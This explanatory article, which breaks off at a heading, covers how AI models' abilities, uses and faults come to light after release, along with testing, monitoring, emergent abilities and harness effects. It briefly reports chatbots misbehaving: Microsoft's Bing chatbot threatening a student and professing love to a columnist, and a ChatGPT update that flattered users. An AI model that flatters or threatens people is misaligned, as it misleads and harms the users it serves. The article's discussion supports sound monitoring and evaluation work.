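# Abilities and uses of AI models discovered after release, and how to monitor for them

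## What can be discovered about a model after its release

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This skill lets it answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. Developers test these models before releasing them outside the company, but users still keep finding abilities, uses and faults in the models' replies that the developers did not know about.

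Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic and former vice president of research at OpenAI, said at a generative AI conference in February 2023 that a company has to put a model in front of a million people "before you discover some of the things that it can do". *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), a Washington Post article that also ran in The Day as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, reported his remarks. Amodei's example was OpenAI's model GPT-3. During training, OpenAI noticed that the model could speak Italian and write Python code, which the company had not anticipated. The company learned from a user's tweet after release that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei worried that a developer could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

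Failing to notice that a model can speak Italian is harmless, but an unnoticed ability to break into computers could do damage, and the first person to discover it may not tell the developer.

The million is a figure of speech, not a measured threshold. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that ChatGPT passed a million users within five days of its release. Far fewer people were enough to expose the worst faults of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. According to The Day, a handful of journalists, researchers and analysts with early access ran into them about a week after the launch, when Microsoft spoke of "thousands" of users. How these people used the chatbot seems to have mattered more than how many they were.

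### Ability, use and behaviour

A model's abilities, uses and behaviour are easy to confuse. An *ability* (many authors write *capability*) is something a model can do with suitable input and tools, whether or not anyone has tried it. A *use* is a purpose to which people put a model. *Behaviour* is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, rather than what a determined person can make it do. None of the three follows from the others. For example, a model may be able to write a working computer virus (ability), decline nearly every request for one (behaviour) and be used mostly for school essays (use).

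*Elicitation* means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or further training. Some of this work may go into the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, illustrate what such software can add. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer for browsing websites, picks up changes in the user's email and calendar, and acts without waiting for a prompt. A model that can only send text to a chat window can't do these things, however capable it is.

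*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *model* from the *system* that contains it. Its example is ChatGPT, a system that combined a model (first GPT-3.5, later GPT-4) with a content filter. The distinction matters because even after a developer has tested a model thoroughly, someone else can build a system around it that can do more. So when a developer reports that a model cannot do something, the report covers only what one group of people tried, with one harness, in the time they had. The Centre for Future Generations illustrates this limit with lying. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the testers know that it can lie, but if it lies in none, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

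People can discover a model's abilities, uses or behaviour after its release. Writing websites was an ability that GPT-3 had all along, but nobody at OpenAI had tried it.

In other cases, the developer already knows about an ability, but people find an unplanned use for it. OpenAI already tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, so it knew that ChatGPT could respond to someone in trouble. But OpenAI did not expect so many people to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a notice about an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI wrote that it had seen less of this use even a year earlier and that the use had not been "a primary focus". A discovery of this kind can come from a change in how people use a model, even if the model stays the same.

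The Bing chatbot had a fault that appeared only in ordinary use. It told a student in Germany that he was a threat to its security and privacy, and it professed love to a New York Times columnist and kept returning to it when he tried to change the subject. Microsoft's remedies suggest that the length of the conversation was part of the cause. The company issued an update for long-running conversations, The Day reports, though its spokesman said that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. It then capped the number of consecutive questions a tester could ask on one topic, according to an NPR broadcast carried by the station WFAE (2023). A tester who scores one separate question at a time will miss a fault that builds up over a long conversation.

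Someone who monitors a released model should distinguish between untried abilities, unplanned uses and faults in behaviour, because they leave different evidence. An ability that nobody has tried leaves no trace in the records of past conversations, so the only way to find it is to try it. Unplanned uses appear throughout those records, but no test of the model will reveal them, since a test shows what the model does and not what people want from it. One screenshot is enough to prove that a fault can happen, but finding out whether it happens to one user in ten or one in ten million requires counting cases.

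Some findings do not fit neatly into this scheme. The Centre for Future Generations recounts that two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat certain odd strings of letters. It replied to "TheNitromeFan" with the number 128 and to "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a definition of the word "distribute". This is a fault, but hardly one of ordinary use, since few people would type those strings. It is also a gap in an ability that few testers would have thought to check, repeating a word.

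### Unexpected to whom

Reports of such discoveries tend to call them "unexpected" without saying, as they should, who did not expect them. GPT-3's ability to write Python was unexpected to its developer, OpenAI. In an interview on the site of the investment firm a16z, Amodei said that it had "really surprised" him. But OpenAI found the ability during training, so it had time to think about it before release. The company learned about the JavaScript websites from the public.

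People differed in how much the Bing chatbot's behavior surprised them. Many readers of the published conversations were astonished, but some researchers were not, having warned for years that chatbots trained on human writing would reproduce the bad in it along with the good. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, told NPR when the chatbot had a million testers that the company had "absolutely" expected to find a handful of cases where things went wrong. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), published in Fortune, reported that the chatbot had rattled users months before the launch that made it notorious.

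Mehdi's answer deserves some caution because he gave it after the event, and because expecting something to go wrong is much less specific than expecting a chatbot to declare its love for a journalist. If Microsoft had foreseen the trouble with long conversations, it could have capped their length on the first day. Mollman's report raises the more awkward possibility that the information existed but did not reach the people who decided on the launch, or did not change their decision.

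People at the same developer may also know different things about a model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the flattering update was "slightly off" before its release. A monitoring team therefore needs a dated record of what the developer tested, what its staff suspected and what users had already reported. Without one, nobody can tell afterwards whether a problem went unnoticed, which calls for better tests, or was noticed but not acted on, which calls for a better way to get warnings to the people who decide.

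### How developers check a model before release

*Pre-release evaluation* means the tests that a developer or its partners run on a model before release to learn its abilities, behaviour and risks. OpenAI described its own process in May 2025. The company first tests the model on fixed sets of questions, on subjects such as mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful the model will be. Internal experts also spend a good deal of time talking to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to catch what the scores miss.

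OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, and those that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. It tested for invented facts and deception too, but at that time it used those tests more to follow its overall progress than to stop a launch. For its most advanced models, the company checked whether a release might help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It also had people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful output, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI thus partly addressed Amodei's worry of 2023 by deliberately looking for dangerous cyber abilities. However, such evaluations can find only the dangers that someone has thought to list and the abilities that testers manage to draw out of the model.

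The last step is an A/B test, in which a small share of real users get the new model and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. It counts this as a check before deployment, but some users already have the new model, so testing and release overlap. The ratings measure whether people liked a reply, so they can miss replies that people like but that do them no good.

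### Who sees what afterwards

*Post-release monitoring* is the ongoing collection and study of evidence on how people use a released model, how it behaves, and what the consequences are. Medicine has long done something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of drugs across whole populations, links them to individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning label or take a drug off the market. The practice is less settled for AI. The US standards agency NIST (2026) held three workshops on the subject and reviewed the literature. Its March report mostly lists gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for guidance on basic methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

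This work is hard partly because no single party holds all the evidence. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the evidence into three types and examines who has each. It is a position paper arguing that governments should lead in collecting this information, but its classification is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion.

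| Type of information | What it includes | Who usually has it | Drawbacks of collecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | Which applications and industries rely on a model; volume of use by sector and region | The model's host | The figures are coarse, and they can show competitors where the market has gaps |
| Application use | What people ask for; how far an application lets the model use tools such as a web browser; conversation logs | The application's builder | Logs contain private matters, and users who agree to share them may not be typical |
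| Impacts and incidents | Harms and near-misses; effects on jobs and incomes; refused requests and closed accounts | Outside observers for harms; companies for refusals and closures | An "incident" is hard to define, and a duty to report misuse may reward a firm for detecting less of it |

The *host* in the table is whoever runs the model on its servers. OpenAI is the developer, host and application builder of ChatGPT, so it can follow a conversation from end to end. In other cases, different companies hold these roles. The language-learning company Duolingo built an application on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft hosts a model that the French company Mistral developed. The application builder then receives what its users type. The host also receives and processes it, but the builder and users often expect the host not to examine it, so the host may limit itself to anonymous processing for safety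 and commercial purposes. A developer that leaves hosting to others relies on them for information about how its model is used.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it. If a customer runs the model on a rented cloud server, a host still handles the data. If people run it on their own machines, there are many small hosts, and Stein and colleagues expect that collecting information at scale would be difficult. The developer may then learn of a new ability or a harmful use only when somebody publishes it.

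Users see their own conversations and, sometimes, what resulted from them. Outside researchers, journalists and officials see what users and companies choose to make public, as well as survey results, such as those from the US Census Bureau's questions to businesses about their use of AI. When Stein and colleagues wrote, civil society groups did most of the public monitoring, but they had little capacity and restricted access to company data.

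Recruitment, one of the paper's examples, shows how the evidence of a problem can be split among different parties. Suppose that many employers screen applications with software built on the same model, and that the model gives lower scores to applicants with certain names. A rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection. The firm that sells the software has the applications and the scores, but only for its own customers. The host could see that a lot of traffic comes from recruitment, but it does not know who got the jobs. Somebody has to combine all this information to learn that one model is producing the same bias across an industry. The paper calls this "interconnected" monitoring.

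Use has since grown far beyond Amodei's million. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in the spring of 2025. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI gave a figure of more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat, citing Business Insider. At that size, something that happens to one weekly user in a million happens to about 1,200 people every week, but a trial on 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The count leaves out people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' applications. An undated OpenAI announcement put the traffic through its programming interface, which those applications use, at over 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute.

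These numbers all come from the company, as does its account of how use has changed, though that account fits the episode of personal advice. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people take on a broader range of tasks the longer they use ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2026, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said that early use had been mostly help with writing and coding, and that over the past year users had moved into health, finance and looking up people, places and products (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). Test questions that matched what people asked in one year may therefore match it poorly in the next, even if the model has not changed.

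## Why testing before release misses abilities

Test questions become outdated as people's habits change, but even a test that perfectly matched current use would miss some of a model's abilities. During training, a language model may learn any skill that helps it predict text, and developers don't choose these skills one by one. They therefore have no list of the model's skills when training ends and have to search for them.

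### Inputs without limit

A language model accepts any text, and even the short inputs are too numerous to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber what any team could try. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) points out that whole areas of competence may therefore stay unknown until somebody happens to type an input that requires them.

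A model can fail a test a hundred times and still have the ability being tested. The failures may come from the wording of the request, a missing tool, too little room to reason, or bad luck, since chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. One success is enough to prove the ability, unless luck or memorization could explain it. A model that knows nothing will get a four-option question right a quarter of the time, and a model can also repeat an answer from its training data.

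A product's purpose does little to limit what people type into it, as the video game AI Dungeon shows. Its makers *fine-tuned* GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, meaning they trained it further on suitable examples. Players then found inputs that got the model to discuss any topic they liked. Testing only the storytelling would have missed most of what players could get it to do.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested their own models on recommending items to users, a job that people rarely gave to language models at the time. Larger models did better, with minimal effort from the researchers and very little training data for the task. This surprised the researchers, who learned it only because they ran the experiment. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper on rules for the most capable models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues judged it nearly impossible to test exhaustively for everything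 such a model might do well.

### A smooth average and uneven abilities

A developer that can't test everything might hope to forecast a model's abilities instead. Developers can forecast a model's *loss* very well. The loss measures the model's average error in predicting text, and it is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. As developers increase the model's size, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training (*compute*) in the right proportions, the loss falls along a power law, a curve that looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

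Models with lower loss score better on many tasks, on average. Ganguli and colleagues think this makes it less risky to invest in a bigger model, but they stress that the average doesn't show how scores on particular tasks change. GPT-3 came in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models improved similarly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, when guessing gets 25%, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

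Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than any single day. One task is a tiny fraction of the text a model can produce, so performance on it can change a lot while average performance barely changes.

A released model doesn't gain abilities by itself, because its parameters stay the same unless somebody changes them. But a developer who knows one model well can't simply extrapolate to the next, larger one, and so may not think to test for abilities that the earlier model lacked.

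Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model of much the same kind with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the same test without the major design changes they had proposed.

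### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above that level. They list dozens of examples. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

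Their argument starts with a model that gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*. In their illustration, the loss per token falls smoothly as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one. This makes *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the answer has *L* digits and the test gives a mark only if all of them are right. The model's accuracy will be about *p*^*L*. If the test counts wrong digits instead, the score will be about *L*(1 − *p*). For a five-digit answer, this gives:

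| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The number of wrong digits falls linearly with *p*. The chance of a perfect answer stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though the model itself hasn't changed suddenly. The formula treats the digits as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they aren't, but its curves look much like the published ones. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will most likely score zero on a hundred questions.

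Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored each answer both ways. When they counted the digits that needed correcting, performance rose steadily instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For a family of Google models called LaMDA, the jumps on the multiple-choice tests disappeared once the score took account of the probability the model gave each option. They also produced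 "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by picking a suitable score, though they knew of no earlier reports of such abilities in these networks.

In an article from Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the researchers' university, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities in larger models. The experiments don't fully support that suggestion. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the usual scores stayed flat, so they knew that a score can hide progress. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply.

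Other researchers doubt that scoring alone explains sharp gains. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that sharp gains appear when a model's loss drops below a critical level, and concluded that the choice of score cannot be the only cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a threshold that no change of scoring can remove. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes its input in successive layers, and it needs a minimum number of them to solve one kind of retrieval problem at a given difficulty. This is a solid counterexample, but it covers only one kind of problem and doesn't show how many everyday abilities work the same way.

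Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly under a pass-or-fail score but gradually under a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every graph, most of the difficulty of finding out before release what a model can do remains. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. In the table above, raising accuracy per digit from 70% to 90% turns a calculator that is wrong five times out of six into one that is right more than half the time, and a user would reasonably call that a new ability.

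They also doubt that developers can pick the right smooth measure in advance. A wrong answer to a maths problem could count as nearly right because the number is close, or because the model's only mistake was to multiply where it should have divided, and the two choices lead to different forecasts. A smooth measure also only helps with tasks that somebody has thought to measure, and nobody at OpenAI had a curve for writing JavaScript websites.

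The sceptics' work offers practical advice on testing for abilities that a developer already worries about. If testers give partial credit and ask many questions, they may detect a weak ability in a small model before it becomes useful in a larger one.

### What people add to a model after release

Testers can ask for exactly the right thing and still get a poor result because they have not equipped the model as well as someone later will. Anderljung and colleagues list five techniques that bring out new abilities in a model already in use.

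Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on data for a particular task. For example, a model can learn to detect propaganda from labelled samples. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to work through a problem in steps without changing its parameters. Sometimes the phrase "Let's think step by step" is enough, and users were still discovering tricks of this kind after release. Connecting the model to external tools lets it pass a calculation to a calculator or look up a fact in a search engine. In automated prompt engineering, a language model writes and tests many versions of a prompt, which makes it much easier to find the best wording. Programmers can also build the model into a larger program, for instance with the software framework LangChain.

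Each of these can be a *post-release enhancement*, a technique or tool added after release that improves a model's abilities. All of them except fine-tuning leave the model itself unchanged.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much such techniques add. Their category is a little wider, since it includes anything done after the expensive main stage of training, whether before or after release. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a quiz are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into the amount of extra training compute that would have achieved the same thing. They call this the *compute-equivalent gain* and calculate it in four steps:

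1. Take a model trained efficiently with compute *C*, and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute *C*, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the larger version took about 8.7 times as much (540/62). On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, step-by-step prompting improved the smaller version's score by more than moving to the larger version did. The compute-equivalent gain from the prompting is therefore at least 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9. The prompting required no training,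 but it made answers up to ten times longer, so they took more compute to generate.

Most of the enhancements in the study had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. When an enhancement required fine-tuning, this typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that went into GPT-4. At that price, fine-tuning would typically cost less than $500,000, and the cheapest cases, which took less than 0.01% of the training compute, would cost less than $5,000. Far more organisations can therefore afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

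An enhancement can even make an older model outperform its successor. Researchers ran GPT-3.5 inside LATS, an agent program that lets a model test its code, reflect on its failures and explore alternatives. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on a programming test than GPT-4 did with a basic prompt. This took about 80 times as much computing per problem.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took results from other researchers' papers, which may have used benchmarks chosen to favor the technique being tested. Many gains are also narrow. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but no significant gain in translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models. One of their extrapolations gave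 a gain of 1,200,000, and they say some of these estimates seem implausibly high. A huge figure may only mean that extra training compute does little for the task.

The measure also can't be used when the bare model can't do the task at all, because there is no sensible *C*′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues give chemical synthesis as an example. These cases would surprise a developer most.

### One model, two scores

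Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but their scores still depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needs. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

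The lower score, 62.7%, comes from the Standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. This harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The higher score, 99.9%, comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, a feature that condenses a long session so that the model can draw on its earlier work. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the figure for an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers". The 99.9% measures how well the model does with the features that its own developer designed for it.

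The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At equal settings, the gap looks like this:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter, Astra beat its best score in the Standard harness by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. At maximum effort, the run cost $17,332 in the Provider Adapter and $26,098 in the Standard harness, so a tester using the Standard harness could have spent more money on a test that showed less of what the model can do.

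OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had a score of 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to figure out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

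ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already used both settings, so people who used GPT-5.6 Sol in those products had a more capable system than the one on the leaderboard. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if the whole difference came from the new model.

Outsiders can build harnesses too. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, say they reached 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose listed score was 30.16%. This is their own claim, and it also compares results from two different harnesses, so it doesn't measure how much their software added.

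Testing models with the same minimal harness is a fair way to rank them but a bad way to find out the most that each can do, which a developer needs to know to rule out a dangerous ability. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of ability considered dangerous, to allow for enhancements nobody has invented yet.

### What users bring

A developer's own testers have some advantages over the public. They know how the company trained the model, and with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's staff could see what the official harness was doing wrong. But no test team includes every kind of specialist, and a model's users may come close. Anderljung and colleagues write that users have exceeded developers' expectations in finding new abilities, and borrow the term "capabilities overhang" for abilities that a model has before anybody knows how to bring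 them out.

Specialists know which questions to ask and can recognise a good answer. Wei and colleagues' list of abilities includes answering questions in Persian. A tester who doesn't read Persian would be unlikely to try this and couldn't judge the result. The Persian test came from BIG-Bench, whose organisers collected tasks from many contributors.

Users also have data that testers lack. AI companies often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and the right data can matter more than the model's size. To make Minerva, researchers fine-tuned PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, keeping the mathematical notation that ordinary cleaning removes. On the hardest maths benchmark in the comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Few customers could repeat this, because the fine-tuning took about 10% of the original training compute.

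A model's abilities also depend on its tools, as Anderljung and colleagues illustrate by comparing it to a carpenter. In 2023 Boiko and colleagues connected several copies of GPT-4 to the web, the manuals for their laboratory equipment and a liquid-handling robot. Given a short instruction such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the system could look up the substance, work out a procedure and write the code for the robot. A tester with only a chat window could have learned that GPT-4 knows some chemistry without discovering that it could run an experiment when given these tools.

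Testing can also miss abilities that appear only when a model makes many attempts at a problem. AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs and keeps those that pass some example tests, did better with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem than with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the extra attempts improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 100-fold would have. This method works only where somebody can check the results easily, but users often can, for example by running the program.

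Some discoveries take time. Years after GPT-3's first release, nobody had yet tried the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp" on it.

The evidence that users find abilities testers miss consists mostly of individual examples. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which argues for regulation, supports this claim with examples rather than a count of how often the public found an ability that a competent test team had looked for and missed. Many of the people in these examples were also researchers with time and equipment, so it is hard to tell how much of users' advantage comes from expertise and how much from the number of attempts. This matters because a developer can hire chemists and lend them a robot before release, but can't match the number of attempts a billion people will make.

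## Abilities that users found in released models

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020 and let selected people try it in a private test that summer. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an MIT Technology Review article from the same summer, reports that OpenAI wanted outside developers to help it explore what the model could do. Within weeks, they had found at least one ability that was new to OpenAI.

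### Web pages from a description

On 13 July 2020 the web developer Sharif Shameem tweeted that he had used GPT-3 to build "a layout generator where you just describe any layout you want". *OpenAI’s GPT-3*, a web page that collects reactions to the model, includes the tweet. The generator wrote its layouts in JSX, a notation that JavaScript programmers use to describe what a page looks like. Shameem's tweet fits Amodei's account of how OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make JavaScript websites, though Amodei didn't name the user.

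Shameem typed requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", and GPT-3 wrote the code. In an example from Business Insider, he described Google's home page (the logo, a search box and two grey buttons) and got a copy of it. Anyone can check such code by opening the page in a browser, so there was little doubt that the generator had worked in these cases. The watermelon button is better evidence than the Google copy, because Google's home page is among the most familiar on the web and GPT-3's training data may have included very similar code. We can't tell from either example how often the generator failed.

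It's also unclear how much Shameem added to the model. MIT Technology Review wrote that he had tweaked GPT-3 to produce HTML, the basic code of web pages. According to Business Insider, he trained it on code samples from code-sharing sites such as GitHub. If he trained it further, his tweet shows what GPT-3 could quickly learn to do, which may be more than it could do when OpenAI released it.

Jordan Singer, a product designer at the payments company Square, gave GPT-3 a few plain English descriptions of smartphone apps, each with the code for building the app in Figma, a design tool. GPT-3 could then write the Figma code for a new app from a description alone, such as one for posting and viewing photos. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) reports that the code was sometimes flawed but typically worked after a tweak or two. Singer put his examples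 in the prompt, a technique called *few-shot learning*, which doesn't change the model's parameters. His experiment is therefore better evidence than Shameem's of what GPT-3 could already do, though only Singer judged the results.

In May 2020, two months before Shameem's tweet, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman showed a language model writing code from English instructions at Build, Microsoft's conference for developers. The New York Times therefore overstated how little OpenAI knew when it called this behaviour "entirely new" and said that it had surprised even GPT-3's designers. Altman presented the ability as one that had been unexpected at first, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI That Creates Offspring*. VentureBeat (2020) found the demonstration incredible to see but "not terribly practical".

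The model on stage wasn't plain GPT-3, however. It wrote Python, and WIRED later described it as a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code from GitHub. So by May 2020 OpenAI knew, and had told an audience of programmers, that a language model could turn a description into a Python program. In July it learned that people could get web pages out of GPT-3 as well. The programmer John Carmack, known for early 3D games such as *Doom*, still wrote of the "almost accidental" discovery that GPT-3 could "sort of write code". Even well-informed people may not hear of an ability that a developer has announced until a user demonstrates it.

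### From GPT-3 to Codex

In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 specialised in programming. *Language & Coding Creativity* (Murati, 2022) comes close to describing Codex as the company's response to Shameem's tweet. In it, Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, credited outside developers with demonstrating that GPT-3 could build web pages from instructions, and called more advanced programming languages such as Python "the next stage".

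However, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Codex, reports that OpenAI collected the model's training data in May 2020, before the tweet. The data came from 54 million public collections of code on GitHub. The researchers had noticed early on that GPT-3 could write simple programs from *docstrings*, the short descriptions that Python programmers attach to code. This interested them because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code.

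Amodei explained the reasoning behind Codex in his a16z interview. Perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had gathered from the web was Python. If a model could learn to program from so little code, which nobody had carefully selected, it would probably do much better with more. OpenAI built Codex after discovering that its model could program, and users found that this ability extended further than OpenAI had checked.

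To test Codex, Chen and colleagues created HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones, which Codex might have memorised. Each problem had about eight automatic checks on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3 solved none.

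OpenAI's researchers had already watched GPT-3 write simple programs, and Singer was getting usable app designs out of it, but someone who saw only its score of zero on HumanEval might have concluded that it couldn't program. HumanEval was too hard to detect a weak ability. Singer also gave the model worked examples and fixed its mistakes, which the test didn't allow.

The number of attempts matters too. Chen and colleagues had a model write 200 programs for each problem, counted the number *c* that were correct, and estimated the chance that a random selection of *k* of them would include at least one correct program:

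pass@*k* = 1 − C(200 − *c*, *k*) / C(200, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If only one of the 200 programs works, a single attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, while a selection of 100 has a 50% chance of including the working program. One problem printed in the paper, which asks for the function that undoes a simple scrambling of text, had a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt.

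Across all the problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. As with AlphaCode, the gain depends on identifying which program works. A version of Codex with additional training solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers picked from 100 programs by running the checks, but 44.5% when they picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. A programmer who tests each program can therefore find considerably more ability in the same model than someone who has to rely on the program it ranks first.

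People outside OpenAI were also the first to notice, through informal use, that GPT-J programmed better than OpenAI's existing GPT models. Researchers elsewhere had trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on text that included 8% code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI confirmed the finding with HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the model was unlikely to have seen. GPT-J solved more than 11% of them with one attempt at each. Testing a model on unseen problems in this way is a good method for verifying a user's discovery.

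### What GitHub's engineers added

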